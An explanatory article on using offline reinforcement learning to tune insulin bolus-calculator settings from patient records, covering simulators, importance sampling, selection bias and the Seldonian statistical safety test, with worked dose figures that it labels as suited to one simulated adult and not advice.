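# Reinforcement learning for personalised insulin dosing: learning dose settings from patient records, and the risks

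## Insulin dosing as a problem of learning from records

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that leaves the body short of insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, puts the number of people with the disease at 9.5 million in 2025. They depend on synthetic insulin, and they or a device they wear must set the dose several times a day. Most of these doses depend on a few numbers specific to the patient. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for decisions that score well over time, is one way to improve those numbers or replace them with a more elaborate dosing rule. Its offline form learns only from records of past treatment, so no patient has to receive doses chosen by a partly trained program.

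### Treatment and its two errors

Basal insulin holds glucose steady between meals and overnight. Bolus insulin covers the carbohydrate in a meal or lowers glucose that is already too high. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), with hypoglycaemia below that range and hyperglycaemia above it. Time in range, the percentage of time that glucose is within these limits, is a common summary of how well treatment works. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

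Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage over years, although a near-total lack of insulin can make a person dangerously ill within a day or so. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, which causes harm within minutes to hours. *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, a machine learning library, lists palpitations, sweating and hunger among the symptoms of low glucose, and then confusion, coma and death. Injected insulin can't be taken back out, but the person can eat sugar or receive glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and wait for the insulin to wear off.

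Many people now wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that gives a reading every few minutes, and a pump that delivers insulin through a small tube. A hybrid closed-loop system connects the two with a control algorithm that reads the sensor and automatically adjusts the basal insulin. It is called "hybrid" because the user still has to do some of the work. According to UVA Health, the University of Virginia's hospital system, users must enter their meals and exercise, and the devices perform best overnight, when there is neither.

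Most commercial systems use one of two kinds of algorithm. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and target, the accumulated gap and the rate of change. A model predictive controller forecasts glucose with a simplified model of the body and picks the dose with the best forecast. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) describes both as robust and easy to interpret, but notes that PID controllers tend to give too much insulin after meals and that the simplified models miss much of how glucose behaves. These weaknesses are the main argument for trying reinforcement learning in these devices.

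### The bolus calculator

The simplest dosing rule in use is a formula with two personal settings:

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor (CF) is the expected fall in glucose, in mg/dL, from one unit. Both are denominators, so a smaller setting means a larger dose. When glucose is below target, the second term is negative and reduces the dose.

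Suppose a person with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 108 mg/dL is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5, the dose is 6.0 units for the meal plus 5.8 for the correction, or 11.8 units in total. With a CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10, it is 7.1 plus 7.2, or 14.3 units.

Both pairs come from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) simulated 300 days under each pair for one virtual adult. The first pair was close to the best available for that adult, while the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia. The formula gives a rough idea why. If one unit really lowers this adult's glucose by 12.5 mg/dL, the second pair's 2.5 extra units bring it to about 77 instead of 108, which is still in range. But if the person counts a 50 g meal as 60 g, glucose ends near 64, which is hypoglycaemia. The same miscount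 under the first pair ends near 96, so a setting that is only a little too strong leaves too little margin for everyday mistakes.

These numbers suit one simulated adult. They are not typical, and they are not advice for anyone.

The formula also ignores insulin on board, which is the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. Emerson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that each dose declines in a straight line to zero over four hours, so about 5.9 units of an 11.8-unit dose remain after two hours. If the person then reads 180 mg/dL again and asks for a correction without eating, the formula returns another 5.8 units, although the insulin already in the body would cover it. A calculator that subtracts insulin on board would return zero. Thomas and colleagues kept the simpler formula because they followed an earlier experimental design that used it.

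### Why the settings vary

People differ widely in how they respond to insulin. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) built a population of virtual patients to resemble real ones. The adults' CRs range from 7.2 to 29.5 grams per unit, so the dose for the 60 g meal above ranges from 8.3 units down to 2.0, before any correction.

CF is usually first estimated with the "1700 rule", which divides 1,700 by the total number of units the person takes in a day. Cobelli (2022), one of the designers of that simulator, gives an average daily total of 47 units for its virtual adults and an average CR of 10.5. The rule gives a CF of 36 for 47 units, and an adult with those settings would need 7.7 units for the worked meal. The 11.8 units that suit the other adult would be about 4 too many. At 36 mg/dL each, those extra units would lower glucose to 146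 mg/dL below a target of only 108. In practice, the body would counteract such a fall and the person would presumably eat something, but the arithmetic shows that one person's settings are a poor guide to another's.

The dose settings a person needs also change over time. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2015) report in *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* that insulin worked less well after breakfast than after lunch and dinner in people with type 1 diabetes, although the group was too small for the difference to reach statistical significance. In many people, glucose also rises in the early morning as the liver releases more of it, which is called the "dawn phenomenon". Exercise temporarily strengthens insulin's effect and can cause hypoglycaemia (Dalla Man, Breton and Cobelli, 2009, *Physical Activity into the Meal Glucose–Insulin Model of Type 1 Diabetes*). Illness and stress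 also change how a person responds to insulin.

Clinicians set insulin doses by trial and review. They start from the patient's history, a rule of thumb and their own experience, then check how glucose responded. Dalla Man and colleagues formalised this process for their virtual patients. Each one eats 50 g of carbohydrate, and the right bolus brings glucose back to between 85% and 110% of its starting level after three hours, with a peak 40 to 80 mg/dL above the start and no reading under 90 mg/dL. The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is then 50 divided by that bolus. A real patient cannot repeat the same breakfast under identical conditions until the right bolus is found, so the clinician works from a few weeks of noisy records. An algorithm that learns from records tries to do the same job while coping better with the noise.

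### The same problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the patient that affects what happens next, including glucose, insulin on board, food in the stomach and the previous day's exercise. Nobody observes all of it, and the bolus calculator uses only the glucose reading and the size of the meal. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule that maps what is known about the patient to a dose, such as the bolus formula with CR 10 and CF 12.5. Changing the settings to CR 8.5 and CF 10 gives a different policy, so searching for better settings means searching for a better policy.

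The reward is a score for how well things are going at a given moment. Thomas and colleagues penalised every minute of the day in proportion to the squared distance of glucose from 108 mg/dL, and made the penalty twice as heavy below that level as above it. A minute at 144 mg/dL gets a penalty of 0.40, and a minute at 72, equally far below 108, gets 0.80. The return is the total or average reward over an episode, which here is the average over the minutes of one day.

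A daily average can hide a short period of dangerously low glucose. Under this reward, half an hour at 50 mg/dL lowers the day's return by about 0.04, while three hours at 160 mg/dL, which is inside the healthy range, lower it by about 0.10. An algorithm that maximises only the return would choose the half hour at 50 over the three hours at 160, despite the double penalty on low glucose.

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the records, human or automatic. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, a physician first proposes a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the behaviour policy draws a new pair at random from those ranges every morning. If the virtual adult had used a single pair throughout, the records would contain no evidence about any other pair, so the algorithm could not compare it with others. Real patients rarely change their settings every day,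 let alone at random, so daily random changes are a generous assumption about the data.

### Online and offline, daily and every three minutes

An online algorithm learns by choosing doses, measuring their effect on glucose and revising its policy. Some of its early doses will be bad because it has little data to learn from. It also needs a lot of training. Emerson and colleagues cite two online studies that developed personal dosing policies using 7,000 days (more than 19 years) and 1,530 days (more than four years) of simulated data. As they argue, it would be unethical to let such an algorithm control a real person's insulin for that long with no guarantee of safety.

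An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and doses no one while it trains, so the danger to patients begins when someone first uses the resulting policy. If an online algorithm overestimates the benefit of a large dose, the fall in glucose after the dose soon corrects the estimate, but offline training provides no such correction. The algorithm has to estimate how a new policy would have performed using data logged under a different one, and the estimate is least reliable for doses that rarely appear in the records.

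How often the algorithm decides matters as much as where its data come from. The Seldonian Toolkit treats the choice of CR and CF as a single action at the start of the day. The algorithm searches a small rectangle of possible settings, whose limits a physician sets, and outputs two numbers that a clinician can read and reject. The drawbacks are that the policy cannot respond to anything the formula leaves out, and that each day of treatment supplies only one example of a choice and its result.

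At the other extreme, Emerson and colleagues' algorithms set the basal dose every three minutes, or 480 times a day. The state consists of nine glucose values spaced over the past four hours and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active. This policy can react to falling glucose long before the next meal, which a fixed pair of settings cannot do. But insulin acts over hours, so under their four-hour approximation each reading reflects about 80 earlier doses, and the algorithm has to work out which of them helped or harmed. It also has 480 chances a day to choose a dose unlike anything in the records. The resulting policy is a large learned function of eleven inputs, which a clinician cannot check at a glance. Offline learning is plausible in both cases, but the daily version is much easier to supervise.

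### The simulated patients

Almost all of this research uses virtual patients, most of them from the UVA/Padova simulator, built by groups at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a review of sensor algorithms, describes the simulator as 13 differential equations with 36 physiological parameters for each virtual patient. The equations follow carbohydrate from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and insulin from under the skin to the tissues where it acts. A researcher supplies meals and doses, and the simulator returns a glucose curve, with optional sensor and pump errors. Simulating a full day takes under two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*.

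In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. Papers in this field often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which can overstate what the FDA accepted. The acceptance lets developers skip a stage of animal testing before human trials. It does not certify that a policy that does well on virtual patients will do well on real ones, and *Diabetes Technology* states explicitly that good simulated performance does not guarantee this. Simulation is good for ruling out bad algorithms and trying extreme situations.

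The name covers several versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

| Version | What distinguishes it | Response to insulin varies over the day | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First version accepted by the FDA; 300 virtual patients | No | No |
| 2013 | Better account of low glucose; adds glucagon | No | No |
| 2017 | Adds the dawn phenomenon and newer insulin models | Yes | No |
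| T1DMS 3.2 | Commercial product, on the 2013 equations | No | No |
| simglucose | Open Python approximation of the 2008 version; 30 virtual patients | No | No |

In the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal gives the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both versions for single-meal scenarios only, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic because the virtual patients' parameters never change. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, extended the range from a single meal to a single day. Yet Thomas and colleagues simulated three meals a day for months on T1DMS 3.2. Their experiment is still a fair comparison of two learning algorithms, since both were tested on the same virtual adult, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly either would learn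 from a person.

A patient who never changes is easy to learn from, because old records are as informative as recent ones. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes how researchers add daily variation to the 2017 version by multiplying each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%. On a day when sensitivity is 20% above normal, the 11.8 units of the worked meal act like 14.1, which is almost exactly the dose from the settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia. So if the 20% is realistic, ordinary daily variation is as large as the difference between good settings and dangerous ones, and an algorithm has to detect that difference despite the variation.

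Researchers have linked exercise models to the simulator since at least 2009, when Dalla Man, Breton and Cobelli did so in the study mentioned above, but none of these models seems to have entered the standard versions. Romeres, in a 2020 conference abstract, still described a newly validated exercise model as suitable for incorporation, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, from 2022, notes that the accepted simulator does not include physical activity. Published descriptions of the 2017 version do not list exercise among its additions. The simulator also lacks illness and stress, so researchers who want illness add it themselves. For example, *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* gives each healthy virtual patient a 5% chance of falling ill, with large changes in insulin sensitivity for up to five days.

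Many reinforcement learning researchers use simglucose, a free simulator released for research only by Xie (2018) in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*. Unlike the commercial simulator, it doesn't require them to build every algorithm in MATLAB, a proprietary computing environment. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tests its algorithm on twenty of simglucose's thirty virtual patients.

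There are two reasons to be cautious about simglucose. First, it approximates the 2008 version of the simulator, which has a known weakness at low glucose. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that hypoglycaemia occurred much more often in closed-loop trials in people than that version had led its designers to expect. Simglucose is therefore least trustworthy on hypoglycaemia, the outcome that a safe dosing policy most needs to get right. Second, when the Seldonian Toolkit's developers ran simglucose with mealtime insulin alone, many of the virtual patients reached physically impossible glucose levels within hours at every reasonable pair of settings, so the developers picked one adult whose glucose was steadier. For that adult, the return depended strongly on CF and only weakly on CR. Thomas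 and colleagues had found the reverse for their virtual adult, for whom CF hardly mattered once CR was right. It is hard to tell from outside whether this discrepancy comes from the adults or the simulators.

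## Choosing bolus calculator settings by estimated reward alone

The most direct way to learn a person's CR and CF from records is to estimate the average daily return under each choice of settings and pick the one with the highest estimate. When researchers tried this on a virtual adult with only a few weeks of records, it often chose settings that caused more low glucose than the ones they replaced, even though the reward penalised low glucose twice as heavily as high glucose.

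### The cliff beside the best settings

The experiment grew out of a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning* (Bastani, 2014). Bastani set out to automate the work of a specialist who reads a patient's diary of meals, glucose readings and injections at a clinic visit and then adjusts the two settings. Clinicians encourage patients to come every three to six months, which allows two to four adjustments a year. Where doctors are scarce, Bastani guesses, patients may get one adjustment every two years or none at all. Bastani tested one method that learned from other patients' data and two reinforcement learning methods that learned online, all on twenty virtual patients, and reports that the methods' glucose control was often comparable to an expert's.

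The most useful part of the thesis for later work is a map of how well the bolus formula works at different settings. For one virtual patient, Bastani simulated nine days under each of about 1,600 pairs of CR and CF and scored the resulting glucose. CRs between 4 and 7 scored about 19, close to the best available, while a CR of 2 scored below 2. Near the best CR, the value of CF made almost no difference, because the right meal dose leaves little to correct.

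The map has a sharp drop on the side where CR is too small and the doses are too large. Bastani compares this with the "cliff walk", a textbook problem in which a program must cross a grid. The program loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for each step onto the cliff, but the shortest route runs along the edge. Similarly, the best insulin settings are close to ones that cause hypoglycaemia. An algorithm that is slightly wrong about where the dangerous settings begin can do a lot of harm, so Bastani advises searching cautiously.

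### A search over 27 boxes

Thomas and colleagues adopted this design for their experiment on adult#003, one of the ten virtual adults in their version of the simulator. The adult eats three meals a day at random times and in random amounts. They draw each day's settings at random from the physician's ranges, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF.

The researchers chose these limits after mapping the adult's response over a much wider area, so that the range would include both near-optimal and dangerous settings. A real physician would not have such a map. The experiment is deliberately hard, but it is reasonable because if a physician had already found the best settings, there would be nothing to tune and most algorithms would be safe.

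The algorithm picks a smaller rectangle inside the original range rather than a single pair, and the adult's settings are then drawn at random from that rectangle each day. There are 27 candidate rectangles of various proportions, each covering a quarter of the original area. For example, one might span half the range of CR and half the range of CF.

Boxes have two advantages over single pairs. A clinician can read a box quickly, because it is just two intervals. A box also provides more days of data for evaluation. CR and CF vary continuously, so the records almost never contain more than one day with exactly the same pair, while a box contains a quarter of all the days on average.

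### What a day scores

The day's return averages the reward over 1,441 glucose readings. For a reading of g mg/dL, the exact reward is:

−(g − 108)² / 1623, if g is below 108

−(g − 108)² / 3246, if g is 108 or more

The odd divisors come from a change of units. In mmol/L, the target is 6 and the divisors are 5 and 10.

A perfect day scores zero and every other day scores below zero. Doubling the penalty for low readings understates how much more dangerous they are. A minute at 54 mg/dL, which is 54 below the target, has a penalty of 54² / 1623, or 1.80. A high reading gets the same penalty when it is only about 1.4 times as far from the target, which is 76 mg/dL above it, or 184. An hour at 54 therefore lowers the return by as much as an hour at 184. But a person at 54 needs sugar promptly, while 184 is barely outside the healthy range and common after a meal.

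Thomas and colleagues took this reward from Bastani's thesis and do not defend it as the right one, since their aim was to compare algorithms. Bastani had considered the imbalance between the dangers of low and high glucose, and points out that a patient can repeatedly pass out from low glucose while having a normal A1C, the standard clinical blood test, which reflects average glucose over two to three months. Bastani therefore introduces a score that falls exponentially below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) but only linearly above 8 mmol/L (144 mg/dL), which distinguishes the two dangers more sharply than the squared penalty does.

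### Estimating a box from logged days

The algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate how the adult would do under each box, based on days when the settings came from the whole range.

Let s be a pair of settings and R(s) the adult's average return on days with that pair. Let p_new(s) be the probability density with which a candidate box draws s. The value of the box is then:

V = ∫ p_new(s) × R(s) ds

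The logged settings came from a different density, p_log(s). Multiplying and dividing by it leaves V unchanged:

V = ∫ p_log(s) × [p_new(s) / p_log(s)] × R(s) ds

This is now an average over the kind of days in the records, with each day weighted by the ratio in brackets. The algorithm can therefore estimate V by multiplying each logged day's return by its weight and averaging over all n days. The method works because the adult's body responds to the dose the same way whoever or whatever chose the settings, so R(s) is the same under both policies.

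Here the policy makes one choice a day, so the importance sampling weight is a single ratio. In most uses of importance sampling in reinforcement learning, the policy makes many decisions in each episode, and the weight is a product of one ratio per decision. Such products tend to be either huge or close to zero.

The full range is 2.5 wide in CR and 5 wide in CF, an area of 12.5, so p_log is 1/12.5, or 0.08, everywhere in that range. A box with a quarter of the area has a density of 0.32 inside and zero outside. Days inside the box therefore get a weight of 0.32/0.08, or 4, and days outside get zero.

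In this basic form, the estimate depends too much on how many days happen to fall in a box. With 40 days of records, a box should contain about 10 days, but 7 or 13 would be quite ordinary. Suppose every day in the box has a return of −0.11. With 10 days, the estimate is 4 × 10 × (−0.11) / 40 = −0.11, the correct value. With 7 days it is −0.077, and with 13 it is −0.143. Because all returns are negative, a box looks better when fewer days fall in it, and an empty box would get the best possible estimate, zero.

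In 2017, Thomas and Brunskill introduced a correction for "unequal support" that removes this problem. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the behaviour policy chooses settings inside the box, here 1/4, and divides the total by the number of days with settings inside the box instead of by n. The weight of 4 becomes 1, and the estimate becomes the average return on those days.

Thomas and colleagues reduce the noise in their estimates with a control variate. In general, this technique uses a model to predict each day's return, averages the differences between actual and predicted returns, and adds back the model's average prediction for the box. The model's errors cancel on average because its predictions are subtracted and then added back. Their model was another configuration of the simulator that responds somewhat like adult#003. It was too inaccurate to choose settings by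 itself, because the settings that are best for the model cause frequent hypoglycaemia in adult#003. It still made the estimates less noisy. Results without the control variate were similar but slightly worse.

### Why the logged settings have to vary

The derivation divides by p_log(s), so it fails for any settings that the behaviour policy never chooses. This is why records made under a single pair of settings can't be used to judge other pairs.

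The randomness of the variation also matters. In real records, people usually change settings for a reason. Suppose a clinician lowers a patient's CR during an infection, when insulin works less well. The days with a low CR are then also the days with an infection, and the average return for a low-CR box reflects both. Drawing the settings at random each morning removes this link, so days inside and outside a box differ systematically only in their settings.

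The drawback is that the adult spends some days on poor settings only to produce data. Under the full range, adult#003 spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes a day. For a real patient, somebody would have to decide whether the data justified those days.

### Small differences and noisy days

Within the physician's range, the average return forms a ridge of roughly −0.10 near CR 10 and falls to about −0.18 near CR 8.5, where hypoglycaemia is frequent. The average over the whole range is −0.1116, so even choosing the best box improves on this by only about 0.01.

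Single days vary far more than that. In Thomas and colleagues' 300-day simulations of a good and a dangerous pair, some days scored below −0.5. The mapping took 500 simulated days, or more than 16 months, for every pair on a grid, which is more data than any patient can supply.

Suppose, for illustration, that daily returns within a box have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 75 days of records, a box contains about 19 days, and the standard error of its average is 0.05 / √19, or about 0.011. That is as large as the whole improvement the algorithm is meant to find. Reducing the standard error to half the improvement would take about 100 days in each box, or 400 days of records. The worst boxes are easier to avoid because they differ more from the good ones.

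The noise is also lopsided, because a good day can't score above zero but a day with a deep low can score far below it. If a box produces such a low on 5% of days and the records contain eight days from it, about what a month provides, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight has a deep low. The box then looks better than it is. With 19 days, the chance is still 38%. Settings just past the point where expected reward falls sharply are therefore the most likely to be overrated from a small sample.

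### How often the search increased low glucose

Thomas and colleagues ran the search in 200 trials, each with its own random meals and settings, using between 5 days and a year of records. In each trial, they simulated 500 more days under the chosen box to see how it really performed. They counted the choice as a failure if it led to more low glucose than the original range.

With little data, the search often failed, choosing settings that increased low glucose. The researchers plot the failure rate on a scale that runs to 40%, but they describe only one point in the text, at roughly 75 days, by which time at least 95% of the choices did not increase low glucose. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which had the same outcome over 200 trials.

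One reason for the early failures is that the search always returns a new box, even when it has little data. With five days of records, a box contains 1.25 days on average and has a 24% chance of containing none, so the choice depends on which box happens to contain one good day.

In the trials where the chosen box had a lower true return than the original range, it also caused more low glucose. The reward allows more lows in exchange for fewer highs, but that trade doesn't explain these choices, because their true return was worse overall. An algorithm that knew the true averages would have rejected them, so the failure came from errors in the estimates. A later section covers the separate problem of a reward that specifies the wrong goal.

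The severity of the failures is harder to judge. The measure of low glucose is the part of the return that comes from readings below 108 mg/dL, so it includes healthy readings between 70 and 108. Squaring gives deep lows much more weight, so a minute at 50 counts about ten times as much as a minute at 90. But any increase in the measure counts as a failure, however small. The 2017 version overstates the danger when it claims that the search's choices "could triple the five year mortality rate". The supplement to the 2019 paper makes clear that this figure refers to severe hypoglycaemia, and the measure can rise without any severe hypoglycaemia.

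A follow-up by Thomas and colleagues gives better evidence that the problem is real. They repeated the experiment on all ten virtual adults with several definitions of harm, including the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL. The unconstrained search again frequently made things worse. The researchers used the same ranges for CR and CF throughout, although these were poor choices for some of the adults, so the exact rates are a weak guide to ordinary practice.

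The 75 days would fit between two clinic visits, but a 5% failure rate is still one patient in twenty. They are also 75 days of random settings, from an adult whose response to insulin never changes. The number of days needed grows with the square of the noise, so if a real person's daily returns varied twice as much, the same precision would take about 300 days.

### Why the winning estimate is too high

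Each box's average is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. But the highest of 27 such averages tends to be too high, because a box can come top either by being good or because its few days happened to go unusually well.

If all 27 boxes are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, this selection error puts the highest estimate about two standard errors above the true return on average. With the illustrative standard error of 0.011, the selected box would appear to score about −0.09 when its true return is −0.11. No settings in the range can actually achieve −0.09, so the search would appear to find a large improvement where there was none.

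The real boxes overlap, so their estimates are not independent. Each box covers a quarter of the range, so a logged day falls into 27/4, or nearly seven, of them on average. Boxes that share days also share random errors, which leaves fewer separate chances for an estimate to be high by luck. Only four boxes of this size can fit without overlapping, and the highest of four independent estimates is about one standard error too high. If the 27 include four boxes that don't overlap, the inflation for equally good boxes is between one and two standard errors.

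When the boxes differ in quality, selection error can put a bad box first as well as exaggerate the benefit. This is most likely when the estimates are very noisy compared with the true differences, as they are in the first weeks of records.

The developers of the Seldonian Toolkit met an extreme form of the problem when they repeated the experiment on another virtual adult in the open simulator simglucose. At first they let the algorithm choose the size and shape of the box as well as its position, and it shrank the box until only a few days were left inside. Small boxes have noisy averages, and there are so many of them that the algorithm could always find one containing just a handful of good days. Penalising small boxes did not fully solve this, so the developers fixed every box at a third of the original area. The algorithm therefore avoided this error only because people had restricted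 what it could choose.

### Would a heavier penalty on lows help?

If the reward undervalues the danger of low glucose, penalising lows more heavily stops the search from accepting more of them in exchange for fewer highs. But adult#003's failures did not come from that trade-off, and a heavier penalty does little about noisy estimates.

To see why, split the return into a part from high readings and a part from low readings, and multiply the low part by k. The true difference between two boxes in the low part becomes k times as large, but so does the noise in measuring it. Suppose the boxes differ by 0.03 in the low part, with a standard error of 0.015, so the difference is two standard errors. With k = 10, the difference is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.15, so the ratio is still two. Once low glucose dominates the return, making the comparison more reliable takes more days or less noise,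 not a larger k.

The Seldonian Toolkit's version of the experiment penalises low glucose much more steeply, so it comes close to a practical test of whether a harsher penalty is enough. The formula in the tutorial makes the penalty proportional to the distance below 108 mg/dL, but the accompanying code raises that distance to the fifth power, and the reported returns make sense only with the exponent. Under this reward, a minute at 54 mg/dL is penalised as much as a minute at about 315 mg/dL, compared with 184 mg/dL under the original reward. The unconstrained search still sometimes chose boxes with more low glucose than the original range, even with up to 100 days of records. The two experiments used different adults, simulators and ranges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but the results do show that a severe penalty alone doesn't always prevent such choices.

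A steep penalty may even make the estimates worse, because it makes the return depend mostly on the rarest and deepest lows, which a small sample is most likely to miss. In the Toolkit's experiment, a simulated day ends early if glucose falls below 36 mg/dL, and every remaining reading gets the penalty for 36, about 29 points. A day that ends this way at noon scores −14.5 or worse, while the average day under the original range scores about −6.1. One such day can decide the ranking of a box with only a few days in it.

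A heavier penalty, meaning a larger k, also pushes the choice towards larger CRs and smaller doses, which leave glucose higher. For adult#003, Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 boxes and found that every one that improved the true return also increased the time above 180 mg/dL. Some patients and doctors might accept more high glucose in exchange for fewer lows, but somebody has to decide how much more, and the right value of k isn't obvious in advance. Trying several values on the same records and keeping the one that seems to work best would add more selection error.

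Whatever the penalty, the search compares averages without accounting for how many days each one covers. It can therefore change a patient's settings because an average over two days is higher than an average over twenty. Thomas and colleagues propose keeping the same search but adding a statistical safety test, so that the settings change only when the records give enough evidence that low glucose will not increase.

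## Adding a statistical safety test to the same search

Thomas and colleagues added a safety test that uses the same 27 boxes and the same estimates as the unconstrained search. If no box passes the test, the patient's settings stay as they are. In 200 trials on adult#003, the new algorithm never increased low glucose, and with about five months of records it found an improvement every time.

### What the algorithm promises

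The requirement has this form:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the patient's records, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the box it returns. The user defines the function g, which measures harm. In the main experiment, g is the average daily penalty for readings below 108 mg/dL under the new box, minus the same average under the current range. A positive g means that the new box gives this patient more low glucose. The symbol δ is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful change, which is 0.05 here. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets such a requirement "Seldonian".

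The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels. In the UMass Amherst press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's robots are paralysed because they must be certain that they will harm nobody, while Seldon reasons about safety in probabilities. A dosing algorithm cannot guarantee safety with certainty either, because no finite set of records can prove a new setting harmless.

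The 5% limit applies to repeated runs of the algorithm, not to the share of days that include a low. For a given patient, a box either increases low glucose on average or it doesn't, but the records vary by chance. If adult#003 could live through 75 days many times, with different meals and settings each time, and the algorithm ran once on each set of records, at most 5% of those runs should end in a change that increases low glucose.

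The requirement also doesn't limit the chance that a particular new box is harmful, because runs that end without a change count as harmless. If the algorithm changed the settings in only 10% of runs, half of those changes could be harmful and the requirement would still hold. A patient who has just received new settings would probably care more about the chance that those settings are harmful than about the rate across all runs.

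The safety test uses one person's data, and its guarantee applies to that person. Studies of bolus calculators usually test whether a new calculator works better on average across a group, which can hide patients who got worse. An individual guarantee avoids this problem but still permits some harm across a clinic. If 1,000 patients each ran the algorithm once, the requirement would allow about 50 harmful changes.

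Thomas had worked on a more limited version for online advertising, where the only constraint was that the expected return should not fall. That constraint would be too weak for insulin, because fewer highs can offset more lows in the return. The 2019 version lets the user constrain low glucose separately from the return.

### From 27 candidates to one box or none

The algorithm begins with an optimistic figure for the current range. For each of the m logged days it takes the part of the return that comes from readings below 108 mg/dL, which is zero at best and negative otherwise. It averages these values and adds a margin for error:

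upper bound for the current range = average + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the daily values, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier is larger when there are fewer days to average.

The algorithm then works out a pessimistic figure for each box, using only the k days whose settings fell inside it:

lower bound for the box = average − t × s / √k

A box passes if its pessimistic figure is at least as good as the optimistic figure for the current range. A box with no logged days fails. Among the boxes that pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimated return, which counts both highs and lows. If none passes, it returns No Solution Found and the patient keeps the current range.

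Such bounds need estimates that are right on average. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) propose a correction in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* that here turns the estimate into a plain average of the days inside the box. They prove that the corrected estimate is right on average whenever the box contains at least one day. Weighted importance sampling, a common alternative, also reduces noise, but it is biased, so it can't be used with some of the standard bounds.

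Any of these 28 bounds, one for the current range and one for each of the 27 boxes, can be wrong. If all 27 boxes were harmful and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in about 75% of runs. The algorithm therefore allows each bound an error probability of only 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is no more than the sum of these error probabilities (Boole's inequality), so it is at most 0.05.

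When all 28 bounds are right, every box that passes is harmless by the chosen measure, so the algorithm's choice among them doesn't affect safety. The chosen box's estimated return may still be too high, for the same reasons as in the unconstrained search, but now the only effect of that error on the patient is a smaller improvement than hoped.

### How much evidence 75 days give

With 75 days of records, about 19 fall in each box. The multiplier t is then 3.35, and 3.35 / √19 is 0.77, so the pessimistic figure lies 0.77 standard deviations below the box's average. The optimistic figure for the current range is based on all 75 days, so it is only 0.35 standard deviations above that range's average. If daily values vary equally in the box and the current range, the box passes only if its average is better by at least 1.12 standard deviations.

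| Days of records | Days in a box | Margin for the box | Margin for the current range | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 2.10 |
| 75 | 19 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| 150 | 38 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 365 | 91 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

(Margins and improvements in standard deviations of the daily values.)

Suppose, using invented averages and standard deviations, that the low-glucose part of the return averages −0.050 under the current range, with a standard deviation of 0.050. After 75 days, the optimistic figure for the current range is −0.050 + 0.35 × 0.050, or about −0.033. One box averages −0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.030. It is better than the current range, but its pessimistic figure is −0.053, so it fails the test. After 365 days, its pessimistic figure has risen to −0.039 and the optimistic figure for the current range has fallen to −0.042,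 so the box passes. A second box averages −0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Its pessimistic figure after 75 days is −0.027, so it passes at that point.

The second box has fewer lows, and it varies less from day to day, which narrows its margin. This probably explains why the algorithm can sometimes find a solution after only a month, when a box as variable as the current range would need an improvement of 2.10 standard deviations. The published runs also used the control variate, which reduces the noise further.

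The margin addresses a weakness of the unconstrained search, which treats an average over two days like an average over twenty. The margin is 0.74 standard deviations for a box with twenty days and 126 for a box with two, so a box with two good days could pass only if their results were almost identical.

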